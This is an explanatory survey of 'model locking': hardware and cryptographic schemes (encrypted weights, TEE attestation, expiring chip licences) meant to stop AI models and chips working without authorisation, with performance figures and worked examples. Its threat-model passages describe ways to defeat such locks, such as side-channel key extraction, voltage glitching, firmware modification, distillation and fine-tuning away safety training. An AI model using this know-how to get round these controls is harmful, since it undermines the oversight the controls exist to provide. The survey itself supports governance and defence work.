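# Model locking: making AI systems and AI chips stop working without authorisation

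## What model locking is and what every lock needs

Model locking uses hardware and software to prevent people from training, running or moving an AI model without permission from an authority. That authority may be the company that made the model, a chip manufacturer, a national regulator or a treaty body. Some of the parts are already on sale. Data-centre chips can check their own software at start-up and prove their identity to a remote computer, which manufacturers made possible for cloud customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware, reports that locks strong enough for one government to rely on against another do not exist yet.

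A current AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which start out random, by repeatedly adjusting them against a body of data until the model does its task well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, with the weights fixed. Both run on AI chips (also called accelerators), usually graphics processors (GPUs), but inference typically needs fewer of them. So anyone who obtains the file and has some suitable hardware can run the model, however much it cost to train.

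People have proposed locks because of two different worries. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) treats easy copying as a threat to the business of selling models as software. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a "pause button" for dangerous training runs, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. Two rival governments need much more from a lock than a company does, since a company can accept one that only makes theft slower and more expensive.

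### What a lock can act on

The simplest thing to lock is a model's weights. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes chips that would encrypt the weights so that only a chosen set of other chips could decrypt and run them. A stolen copy of the encrypted file would be useless without one of those chips. But the lock would not stop the thief from running other models, including any they train themselves.

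A lock on the chip affects everything the chip runs, including every AI model and unrelated work such as weather simulations. The chip works only while it holds a valid operating licence, which is a signed message that covers a set period or a set amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down.

A lock on a particular computation can be more selective. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a ceiling on the total FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications) used in a training run. Each chip would pass on a signed tally of the computation behind its results, and a secure processor beside the chip would block any step that took the total over the ceiling. Their design, FlexHEG, seals the chip and this processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) later set out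 the technical options for the design. Small jobs would run as before, but the hardware would have to keep a trustworthy record of what it was computing, which is much harder than checking a date.

The lock can also be built into the network's own arithmetic. *LLA* (2025) describes a method in which the developer alters a trained model's weights according to a secret key, so that the model performs badly on any accelerator without that key. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes tying a model to traits of particular hardware, such as the number of clock cycles an arithmetic operation takes. The aim is only to make unauthorised use inconvenient. This is called a soft lock, which makes the model slower or less accurate for unauthorised users, while a hard lock makes it useless to them.

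A commercial chip from the company Taalas goes further than any of these but is less of a lock. Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into the chip's transistors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* reports that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. The customer never receives a file to copy, but the chip has no key, so anyone who holds it can presumably run the model, and nobody can withdraw permission later.

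### Where the term comes from

The vocabulary is new, and people use it inconsistently. Clifford and colleagues wrote of "locking" models into hardware in May 2024. Three months later, Petrie and colleagues proposed encrypting the weights under the heading "Controlling access to model weights". The phrase "model locking" does not appear in their report.

Al Ramiah and colleagues used the phrase for that proposal in September 2025, and they credit Petrie and colleagues with the idea. In their narrow sense of the phrase, the chips encrypt the weights during training, researchers can still train and test the model, and anyone who wants to deploy it or move it elsewhere needs a decryption key from a third party. Their paper treats limits on FLOP and expiring chip licences as separate mechanisms. They also say model locking would take one to five years to develop, citing Scher and Thiergart. But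 Scher and Thiergart's table gives that figure for security good enough to keep weights inside the data centre that trained them, not for encrypting weights, so it isn't a reliable estimate for model locking.

*LLA*, from December 2025, also uses "model locking" as the name for its own method, which makes a network compute correctly only with the correct key. The broad sense of the term covers all of these because it is defined by the effect, which is that the model doesn't work without permission.

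### The cryptography and hardware underneath

Locks draw on a small stock of existing techniques.

Public-key encryption uses two linked keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. For something as large as a model, a faster conventional cipher scrambles the weights, and public-key encryption protects only that cipher's short key.

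A digital signature uses a pair of keys the other way round. The holder of the private key computes a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Operating licences rely on this, so a chip could accept one from a memory stick as safely as from the internet.

Secure boot applies signatures to the chip's own software. When the chip starts, code that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware checks the signature on the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Without this check, an owner could avoid a licence requirement by installing firmware that leaves it out.

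A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Vendors sell it as "confidential computing". It comes with attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running, so that a distant party can decide whether to trust it. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has a version of both. Ansari, drawing on a report by the research institute RAND, describes keys that Nvidia fuses into each GPU at manufacture, a secure boot process that verifies signed firmware, and attestation reports that a TEE on the accompanying central processor checks.

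### The four parts of a lock

Every lock needs an identity to check, a key or licence, an authority that issues it, and a point where refusal takes effect. For example, a developer might let a hospital run its model on sixteen chips in the hospital's basement, but not want the model to go anywhere else.

This lock checks the identity of the chips. Each of the sixteen holds a private key from the factory and uses it to sign an attestation of which chip it is and what firmware it has loaded. The key that opens the lock is a separate one, which decrypts the weights. The developer can send the encrypted weights over any channel, since they are useless without this key, and then encrypts the key separately for each approved chip. The authority is the developer, whose server compares each attestation with a list of the sixteen chips and releases the key only if it matches. In a treaty, the authority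 might instead be a quorum, where at least k of n named parties must sign. Refusal takes effect at decryption, so a cleaner who copies the file from the hospital's disk cannot run the model on other chips.

The same parts turn up in the other kinds of lock, with different contents.

| What the lock acts on | Identity to check | Key or licence | Where refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The chip and its firmware | Decryption key | The weights stay scrambled |
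| Chip | The chip | Signed operating licence | The chip stops or slows |
| A computation | The record of the run so far | Signed permission for a larger run | The secure processor blocks the next step |
| The network's function | The accelerator, by its key or its physical traits | Secret key, or the matching hardware | The outputs degrade or the model slows |

Dividing a lock into these parts shows where it can be attacked. Someone who extracts a chip's private key can impersonate that chip from anywhere. Scher and Thiergart raise this problem for chips that report their own location, but it applies to any identity check. Al Ramiah and colleagues worry about forged licences. An attacker could steal the authority's signing key, or a government could compel the authority to use it. An attacker can also bypass the cryptography by attacking the circuit that blocks operation when the check fails.

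In the hospital's case, the lock checks for permission only once, before use, so the developer cannot withdraw permission afterwards unless the key expires or the chips also need a licence that expires. The lock also doesn't control what the hospital's own staff do with the model on the approved chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that an AI laboratory that trains a model on locking hardware can likewise misuse it internally.

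Some hardware proposals have three of the parts but lack the fourth. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, discusses chips that could give verifiable reports of how much computation or which data a developer used. Such a chip is a lock only if an unacceptable or missing report stops the computation.

### Who might try to break it

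How strong the parts must be depends on the attacker. Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property of a chip, and sorts attackers into three classes.

Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic of the lock by modifying firmware where secure boot is weak, restructuring a workload so that it looks like something else, or exploiting a flaw in the code that validates licences. Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle deal with these attackers if they are properly enforced.

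Well-resourced non-state groups, working from countries that tolerate them, can also physically attack selected chips. They might use commercially available equipment to measure a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions while it handles a secret key, then work out the key from the pattern. Or they might disturb the supply voltage at the right instant to make a licence check give the wrong result. The H100's protections offer limited help against such attacks, because Nvidia designed them to keep cloud customers apart. Ansari quotes RAND's assessment that they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

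Nation states have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips. The more serious danger is that a state's agents could insert a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacturing, because that would reach every chip in a production run.

Ansari therefore argues that a lock need not be perfect. Breaking it should cost commercial and non-state actors more than obeying the rules would, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly relies on detecting violations.

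The argument is persuasive for locks on chips but much weaker for locks on weights. A state that wants to train a forbidden model needs many chips and must defeat the lock on each of them, whereas a thief who wants one existing model may need to defeat a single chip only once. The weights are then an ordinary file, and an inspector who finds the opened chip a month later cannot get them back. Petrie and colleagues write that a high cost of extraction per device is enough against some threats, but that against others the design should ideally prevent even one leak. Scher and Thiergart, who take well-resourced states as their main threat, doubt that the chips doing the decryption would be secure enough.

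### Access through a server, and orders to stop

A lock is for cases in which the model or the chip has left the authority's hands. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a customer without a lock, by closing the account. Many people use leading AI models this way, sending text to the servers and getting an answer back without ever having the weights. But if someone steals the weights, or the company gives them to a partner, closing an account doesn't stop the thief or partner from running the model. Ansari finds that providers of rented computing power can refuse customers in the same way today, and reports that cloud providers already do so widely. Ansari also notes that a customer can get around this by moving to a provider in a less strict country or buying chips outright.

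Scher and Thiergart suggest a scheme that falls between the two. Most of a model would run anywhere, on unmonitored hardware, but a small part of the computation, perhaps a single layer of the network, would run only in a monitored data centre, so nobody could run the model unobserved. They call the idea speculative, and it fails if outsiders can reproduce the missing part.

A lock with an expiring licence works like the dead man's handle on a train: the chip stops unless a fresh permission arrives. An order to stop a running system works only if someone notices the problem and sends the instruction, and the operator receives and obeys it. This difference matters most where there is no obvious operator to instruct. Ansari cites research on training spread over many participants' machines, where a regulator has no single point to target. If each of those machines needed its own licence, the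 regulator could let the licences lapse without finding whoever was in charge.

If a system stops by default, a lost signing key or a missed renewal would halt lawful users along with everyone else, and an enemy might try to cause this on purpose. For this reason, one of Petrie and colleagues' design constraints is that an attacker must not be able to delete the keys that authorise updates.

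## Encrypting model weights so that only authorised chips can run them

Encrypting a stored file is routine, but a model is harder to protect because a chip has to decrypt the weights to do arithmetic on them. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for a large model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares it with the alternatives, including watermarks and user checks built into the model, and concludes that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are currently the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs. Every scheme in this section therefore decrypts the weights somewhere, and its security depends on how well that place is protected.

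### From the training chips to a running model

Petrie and colleagues propose a strict version, in which the unencrypted weights never leave the chips. Once a model has used more than an agreed amount of computation, the secure processor beside each training chip releases the weights only after encrypting them for other chips of the same kind. A large model is spread across many chips, so each chip releases only a piece, or shard. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that the processors encrypt every shard by default.

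As in the hospital example, the processors encrypt the shards with one short data key, then encrypt, or wrap, that key separately for each permitted chip. This produces one very large encrypted file and a list of small wrapped keys.

Before a chip receives its wrapped key, someone has to check its attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes this step for a related case, in which a developer lets outsiders test a secret model. When the protected area starts up, it creates a new key pair and obtains an attestation that covers the public key and the software it has loaded. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the model so that it can be decrypted only with the private key, which exists only inside the protected area. After decrypting the model, the protected area publishes an attested hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders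 can then confirm which model it loaded without seeing the weights.

Nvidia's H100 already has most of the hardware for this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works. Only one small security processor on the GPU appears to have access to the identity key that Nvidia fuses in at the factory. That processor signs the attestation with a second key, derived from the chip's built-in identity. The GPU has to work with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD central processor (CPU), and the two agree on a shared secret from which they derive keys for the traffic between them.

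A locked model's weights would therefore reach the GPU in two steps. The protected virtual machine would decrypt the file with the data key and send the weights to the GPU over the encrypted link. The GPU would then decrypt them again and keep them in its memory. Gu and colleagues point out that the weights must be in plaintext there while the model runs. Nvidia does not claim that its design stops someone who opens the chip package and probes the memory.

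The weights pass through the CPU's protected area before they reach the Nvidia chip, so an attacker has two targets. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's part breaks the lock even if Nvidia's part is sound. The system is also hard to inspect. Gu and colleagues had to work from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages, and they found that a talk on the system and Nvidia's patents name different processors as the one that performs attestation. A company that buys from Nvidia anyway may not mind this, but a government that suspects the manufacturer would, which is why Petrie and colleagues want the secure processor to be open source.

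### Which chips get the key

The widest version lets any compliant chip decrypt the model. A developer could then publish the encrypted file, and the lock would serve to preserve the model's safeguards rather than its secrecy. Petrie and colleagues suggest that users could run the model freely but could not modify the weights without approval. Users can easily modify ordinary published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

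This version is also the easiest to attack, because an attacker can buy a compliant chip. If every such chip held the same unlocking key, breaking one chip would unlock every model released this way. A server could instead encrypt the data key separately for each chip that presents a valid attestation, but breaking one chip would still expose every model that chip was allowed to load.

Petrie and colleagues expect that developers will more often authorise specific chips belonging to partners or customers. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for personal devices, in which a licence ties the weights to one device so that the owner cannot transfer them to another. It presents the idea as new, although Petrie and colleagues had described encrypting weights for specific chips two years earlier. A list of authorised chips also has to be kept up to date, because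 GPUs fail often and each replacement needs its own wrapped key before it can load the model.

In the third version, the encryption works as before, but an outside body decides which chips get the key, so the developer may have a file that it cannot open. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that this body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators, and that it would assess the model's risks first. The scheme could also require several parties to approve a release jointly.

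### Saving a model in the middle of training

A large training run lasts for weeks, and some of its chips will fail. Engineers therefore regularly save the state of the run in files called checkpoints, so that they can resume from the last one. A checkpoint contains the weights, so anyone who obtained an unencrypted checkpoint could run the model on unauthorised chips.

Petrie and colleagues mention backups that only the cluster of chips that made them can decrypt. They raise the idea while discussing limits on how fast a cluster can send data to the outside world, but it suits checkpoints well. The cluster could write them to ordinary disks at full speed and restore them without outside permission, and a thief who took the disks couldn't decrypt the checkpoints.

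The developer can then lose the keys. If only one chip held the key to the checkpoints, its failure would end the run, so several chips need copies, and the cluster needs a way to admit replacement chips. In Petrie and colleagues' design, a chip that detects tampering also wipes its secrets. A false alarm across a whole cluster could destroy months of work, unless the developer had also stored the key on another set of approved chips.

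Protecting a model during training is less convenient than protecting a finished one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that TEEs could in principle protect a model throughout its life, but that using them in training requires larger changes to the infrastructure and makes the model harder to debug. For example, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Nvidia deliberately disables the tools for timing and profiling work on the GPU in confidential mode, because they could leak what the GPU is doing.

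Asad and Grunseid also measured how much confidential mode slows training on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. Training steps took about 11–13% longer, and 24% longer in a test with a more compact number format. Almost all of the extra time was spent encrypting traffic between the GPUs. The slowdown could be much larger for a leading model, which trains on thousands of GPUs in many servers. Confidential mode blocks the direct route by which a GPU normally sends data to a GPU in another server, so the data has to go through the CPU at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training.

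### A worked example

Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights, each stored as one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Split across eight chips, it takes up 125 GB on each, which fits in the 183 GB that Asad and Grunseid found usable on a B200 but not in the 80 GB on an H100. The hospital with sixteen chips could just about fit the model on H100s, with 62.5 GB of weights on each.

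Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers from the CPU to a single B200 at about 10 GB per second. Each GPU has its own encrypted session, so all eight can load at once:

125 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 12.5 seconds

Elsewhere the same paper gives a rate of only 3.5 GB per second, at which the transfer would take 36 seconds. Without confidential mode the rate was 51.6 GB per second, at which it would take about 2.4 seconds.

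The CPU must also decrypt the stored file. One CPU core can decrypt at most about 13.9 GB per second, so the terabyte would take 72 seconds on one core, or 9 seconds on eight. Even with the slower transfer rate, a single core and no overlap between the two steps, the load takes under two minutes. This excludes the time to read the file from disk, which an unlocked model also needs, and the time for attestation, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure.

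The list of keys is tiny by comparison. A typical data key is 32 bytes long. Wrapped with RSA, a long-established form of public-key encryption, it becomes 256 bytes at a common key size, so authorising 10,000 chips adds:

10,000 × 256 bytes = 2.56 megabytes

A newer method, designed to withstand quantum computers, needs about 1,100 bytes per chip, or 11 MB for 10,000 chips. Encrypting the whole model separately for each chip would take 10,000 TB. A developer can therefore add a customer by sending a small message rather than another encrypted copy of the model.

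The disadvantage is that all 10,000 wrapped keys contain the same 32-byte data key. Someone who extracted it from one chip could post it online instead of smuggling out a terabyte of weights, and anyone with the encrypted file could then open it. A developer could reduce this risk by encrypting a separate copy for each customer with a different data key, but would then have to store and send another terabyte each time.

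### Taking permission back

The lock checks for permission only before the model starts running, so chips that are already running it continue after the developer stops releasing the key. The decrypted weights stay in the GPU's memory until someone restarts the machine, cuts the power or loads something else. An operator who knows that the developer has withdrawn permission will avoid doing any of these.

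How the developer wrapped the data key determines whether the next load fails. If the protected area creates a fresh pair of keys every time it starts, as in *Attestable Audits*, it loses its old private key on restart and has to request the data key again, which the developer can refuse. But if the developer wrapped the data key for a permanent key installed in the chip at the factory, the operator can keep the wrapped key on disk and use it after every restart. The developer can decline to add new chips, but it has no simple way to remove the old ones. The permanent key is more convenient for a site with no network connection, so permission is hardest to withdraw from the customers who are hardest to supervise.

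One remedy is to make the protected software shut down every day and request the key again. In the worked example, reloading the model takes two minutes, or about 0.1% of each 24 hours. The software would also need a clock that the operator cannot turn back, which would make the scheme a kind of expiring licence.

The other remedy is to require permission before every answer. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security built a small working example. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a custodian, who owns a model, and a borrower, who will run it on their own machine but should not get the weights.

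The borrower starts a program inside an SGX enclave, which is a TEE on an Intel CPU. The program does not yet contain the model. It sends an attestation to the custodian's server, which checks that nobody has altered the program and that the hardware is isolating its memory. The server and the program then agree on a key, and the server sends the encrypted model. Before each query, the enclave checks with the server that the user has allowance left. A user who has run out must ask the custodian for more, and the custodian can refuse. If the custodian switches off the server, the enclave stops answering queries.

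The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. COVIDNet is tiny compared with a leading language model, and it ran only on a CPU. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) states that the system was not necessarily deployable, because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still needed to be addressed. But the demonstration showed that software inside a TEE can enforce a quota and an off-switch on someone else's machine, which encryption alone cannot do.

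The Institute imagines the United States leasing advanced models to its allies in this way. Allies would have reason to hesitate, because a hospital or ministry that relied on the model would constantly depend on a foreign server. A query would fail if the custodian refused it, the custodian's server crashed or someone cut the cable.

### What confidential GPUs cost to run

Nvidia introduced the first commercial GPU with confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Attestable Audit* (2026) lists the next two generations, Blackwell and Rubin, as having the feature too. Customers can also rent machines protected this way. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented one with an H100 from Google Cloud and ran their tests on it.

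Measurements of how much confidential mode slows a model vary widely. An early benchmark, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), found an overhead of less than 7% for most queries and almost none for larger models. Wang and colleagues found that confidential mode cut the output of a 7-billion-parameter model by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model by 17.5%. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, confidential figure.) They advise operators to reserve 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

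Confidential mode slows servers most when they keep switching between models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which one H100 served three small models, with room for only one at a time. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because the encrypted link slowed every load. With a deadline of 40 seconds, the server answered about 70% of requests in time in normal mode and 50% in confidential mode. With 80 seconds, it answered over 90% in both. The slowdown would affect a company that rents out dozens of locked models on shared chips much more than a hospital that runs one model all day.

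Asad and Grunseid's tests on the B200 help explain the spread. On the same machine, the GPU did its arithmetic at practically the same speed with confidential mode on or off. The delays came from communication, because confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work. One popular program for running language models sends about 185 pieces of work in each round of token generation, which adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a round that would otherwise take 4.5. Bundling the work into a single submission almost eliminates this delay.

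A second delay arises when the CPU reads back each new token. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while this happens, but in confidential mode it has to wait. The wait reduced throughput by 34–39% on an unmodified program. A software patch that lets the GPU continue cut the loss to below 1% on a single GPU. The patch was not yet standard in the main programs when Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026, so an operator who switches on confidential mode without it may see the larger loss.

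Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduces the performance of any model too large for one chip, and no patch removes this loss. For a model with 229 billion parameters, the performance loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, but it reached 14% when the answers were short.

| Study | Hardware | What it ran | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three small models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
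| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unpatched software | A model of 8 billion parameters | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, patched software | A model of 229 billion parameters | About 1.5–3% |

Poor software settings may account for part of the loss that Wang and colleagues saw on the H100, but this is a guess, because they did not trace where the time went. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and may have an interest in reporting a low figure, although they publish bad results as well as good ones. Their largest model had 397 billion parameters, so the trillion-parameter example goes beyond what they tested.

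On this evidence, speed is no longer a strong reason to reject weight encryption for finished models. But none of these benchmarks shows that the lock would withstand an attack. Asad and Grunseid assume that it is secure, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with secure boot switched off.

### Models on customers' machines and phones

Cloud customers usually buy confidential computing to protect their data from the company that owns the machine. A weight lock uses the same hardware to protect the developer's model from the customer. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, confirms that hardware isolation can protect a model this way when the customer controls the machine. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) traces the idea to MLCapsule, a 2021 system that ran a provider's model in an isolated area on the user's own device.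 The user's data stayed on the device, and the provider kept control of the weights.

The customer worries that a sealed program in its basement might copy patient records. *Attestable Audit* describes an arrangement that could help, in which only the weights are secret. The program that runs the model is open source, so the customer can read it and use the attestation to check that the machine has loaded exactly that version. The program also computes a fingerprint of the weights and includes it in the attestation, so the customer can tell whether the developer has replaced the model.

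Phones and other small devices are harder to lock because their GPUs usually sit outside the protected area. An early system called Slalom split the work between the protected area and the GPU. To multiply an input X by a layer's weights W, the protected area adds random numbers R to the input and sends X + R to the GPU. The GPU returns (X + R)W, and the protected area subtracts RW, which it computed in advance, to get XW. This hides the user's data from the GPU but doesn't protect the developer's model, because the GPU needs the real weights to do the multiplication.

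*Amulet* (2025) tries to hide the weights as well. The device downloads an encrypted model, proves its identity through attestation and receives the key inside the protected area. There it decrypts the weights and disguises them mathematically before passing them to the GPU. The GPU computes with the disguised weights, and the protected area converts the results back. This needs no special GPU, but only the mathematical disguise hides the weights once they leave the protected area. The device's owner can study the disguised weights indefinitely, so the lock holds only if nobody finds a way to undo the disguise.

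### Whether the lock binds the developer

The main objection to weight encryption, which Al Ramiah and colleagues concede, is that it does not stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing it. Whether the objection holds depends on who has the keys.

If a developer trains a model on ordinary chips and encrypts the finished weights before sending them to customers, the objection holds completely, because the developer still has the unencrypted weights. It holds equally if the training chips encrypt everything but the developer keeps a copy of the data key. In the Mithril demonstration, which was of the first kind, the lock restricted the borrower but not the custodian, who could do anything with the model.

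The objection is weaker if the training chips generate the data key themselves and never reveal it to the developer, and only an outside body can authorise them to wrap it for other chips. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, inference chips would also refuse to run any model above a certain size without a receipt, a signed record that the model had passed the required evaluations. If the developer could buy only chips of this kind, it would need the same approval as a customer to run the model in its own data centre.

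Even then, the training chips must be able to run the model, because engineers test it throughout training and, in reinforcement learning, it produces a lot of text or code for the training process to score. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let researchers do this without the outside body's key, so a laboratory could use the model for internal work and call it testing. The outside body could cap how much output leaves the training chips, but honest training might need so much output that the cap would catch very little misuse.

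The developer might also avoid using chips that have the lock. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments require such chips for large or high-risk training runs and send auditors to check that laboratories use them. Without such a rule, a developer that objected to the lock could train on chips without the lock that it already owns.

So the objection is correct about anything a developer could set up with today's hardware. It would be much weaker if every large chip needed outside approval to run, but nobody has built such chips, and a government that could force developers to use them would already have a great deal of power over AI.

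### What encryption cannot stop

A user who has permission to ask a model questions can train a second model on the answers. This is called distillation, and the lock does not prevent it because it requires neither the weights nor a key, though the second model may be weaker. *SpliTEE* (2026), which describes a way to run language models partly inside TEEs, states that it does not cover a related attack, in which the user collects enough prompts and answers to work out the model's actual parameters.

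Gomes lists extraction and distillation as one threat and offers TEEs as the hardware defence, which overstates what TEEs can do. They can stop someone from copying weights out of a machine's memory, but they don't prevent distillation, because an imitator can train on a locked model's correct answers just as well as on an unlocked model's. Gomes also lists watermarks and fingerprints, which might help a developer show afterwards that a rival had copied its model.

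A developer can slow imitation by limiting what users receive. The quota in the Mithril demonstration would do this, although it was meant to limit use in general. *Amulet* returns only the model's final label for an image and withholds its confidence scores, because an imitator could learn more with them. Withholding output doesn't help much with a language model, because the customer is paying for the text.

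Running a model on a customer's premises could make it harder to detect someone training an imitation on the model's answers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can notice when one account sends millions of systematic questions. If the model runs on a hospital's computers and the hospital has insisted that the developer cannot see its queries, the developer would also miss any queries sent by an imitator.

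Encryption also fails to protect a model's safeguards if the developer lets customers retrain the model. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples and for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's retraining service, so the weights never left OpenAI's control.

Encrypting weights can restrict only models that developers have not yet released. Gomes reports that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million models, and people can run many of them on home computers. Restricting models that are already public would require a lock on the chip itself.

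## Operating licences that chips must renew

An operating licence locks the chip itself, so when the licence expires, everything running on the chip stops. A model that was answering questions stops responding. A training run can halt even if only one chip's licence has expired, because the chips exchange results at every step and the others have to wait until engineers replace that chip or renew its licence.

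After a chip locks, the model's last checkpoint is still on disk, and the developer can load it onto chips that need no licence. An operating licence therefore restricts a developer only if such chips are hard to get, and data centres already own a great many of them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) therefore proposes adding the licence requirement to existing chips through a firmware update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building it into the circuits of new chips, where it would be much harder to tamper with.

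The idea is usually called offline licensing because a licence can arrive on a physical drive, as Scher and Thiergart mention. The firmware paper credits the idea to two January 2024 reports, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers and the other by Kulp and colleagues at RAND.

### One cycle of a licence

The embedded design relies on small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, but only while it has an allowance left.

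1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero. The block generates a fresh 128-bit random number (a nonce), and the chip's owner passes it to the authority.
2. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that contains this number, and sends the licence back.
3. The block checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. It also checks that the number in the licence is the one it has just generated. If both are right, it adds a set amount to the allowance.
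4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops, and the chip needs another licence.

Without the random number, an owner could save one licence and feed it to the chip again every time the allowance ran out. The signature would still be genuine, since nobody had altered the message. The block requires a different number each time, so the old licence fails the second check.

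An old licence would work again only if the block generated the same number twice. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and each block receives two licences a day for five years. The authority would have signed about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible numbers. The chance that a new number matches any earlier one is therefore about 10^-25, the figure Petrie gives.

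The block holds only a public key, so an attacker who opens the chip finds no secret to steal. Weight encryption is weaker in this respect because it requires the chip to hold a private key worth extracting.

However, a random number doesn't identify the chip that produced it. An approved company could submit numbers from smuggled chips along with those from its own, and the authority would sign them all. To prevent this, each chip would also have to prove its identity with a private key, which would again be a secret that needs protecting. Alternatively, the authority could give each company only enough licences for the chips that inspectors have counted. A company that helped smugglers would then have to leave one of its own chips idle for every smuggled chip it licensed.

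### A firmware version for chips already sold

Petrie's firmware design mostly avoids using the random number. Each licence is a small file that contains the ID of the chip it is for, the number of clock cycles it allows and its own serial number. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a stored licence with the chip's ID, a valid signature and a serial number higher than any used before. It records the serial number, adds the cycles to a meter and lets the chip run until the meter reaches zero.

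The example licence in the paper allows 10^15 clock cycles. Such chips typically run at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last about a week of continuous use.

This design relies on the record of used serial numbers. If the record were in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory, use a licence, restore the old copy and use the licence again. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old copy would also have a valid signature. Petrie therefore suggests keeping the record in eFuses, which the chip can burn but never restore. AI chips already use eFuses to stop owners from reverting to older firmware. If a chip has no suitable memory to spare, Petrie suggests that it instead generate a random number at every start-up, as in the embedded design.

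The H100 appears to have the necessary features, according to Nvidia's product brief, although the brief does not give the number of free fuses. The licence check is simple. Petrie thinks it would probably be easier to write than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work and which users later defeated.

It is harder to get owners to install an update that makes their chips less useful. Petrie suggests legal compulsion, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. Owners would prove through attestation that they had installed the update and burned the fuse that blocks older firmware. A smuggler who already has unlocked chips and doesn't need a warranty has no reason to comply.

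The regulator's authority would also depend on the manufacturer, which signs the firmware containing the regulator's public key. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could release firmware that accepts licences from a different regulator or needs no licence.

### Thousands of blocks on one chip

A firmware check happens in one place, so an attacker who defeats it has unlocked the chip. The embedded design would spread thousands of blocks across the chip, each controlling a different piece of its work. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of these blocks without damaging the adding and routing circuits mixed in with them.

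Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures, and that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The arithmetic is correct:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

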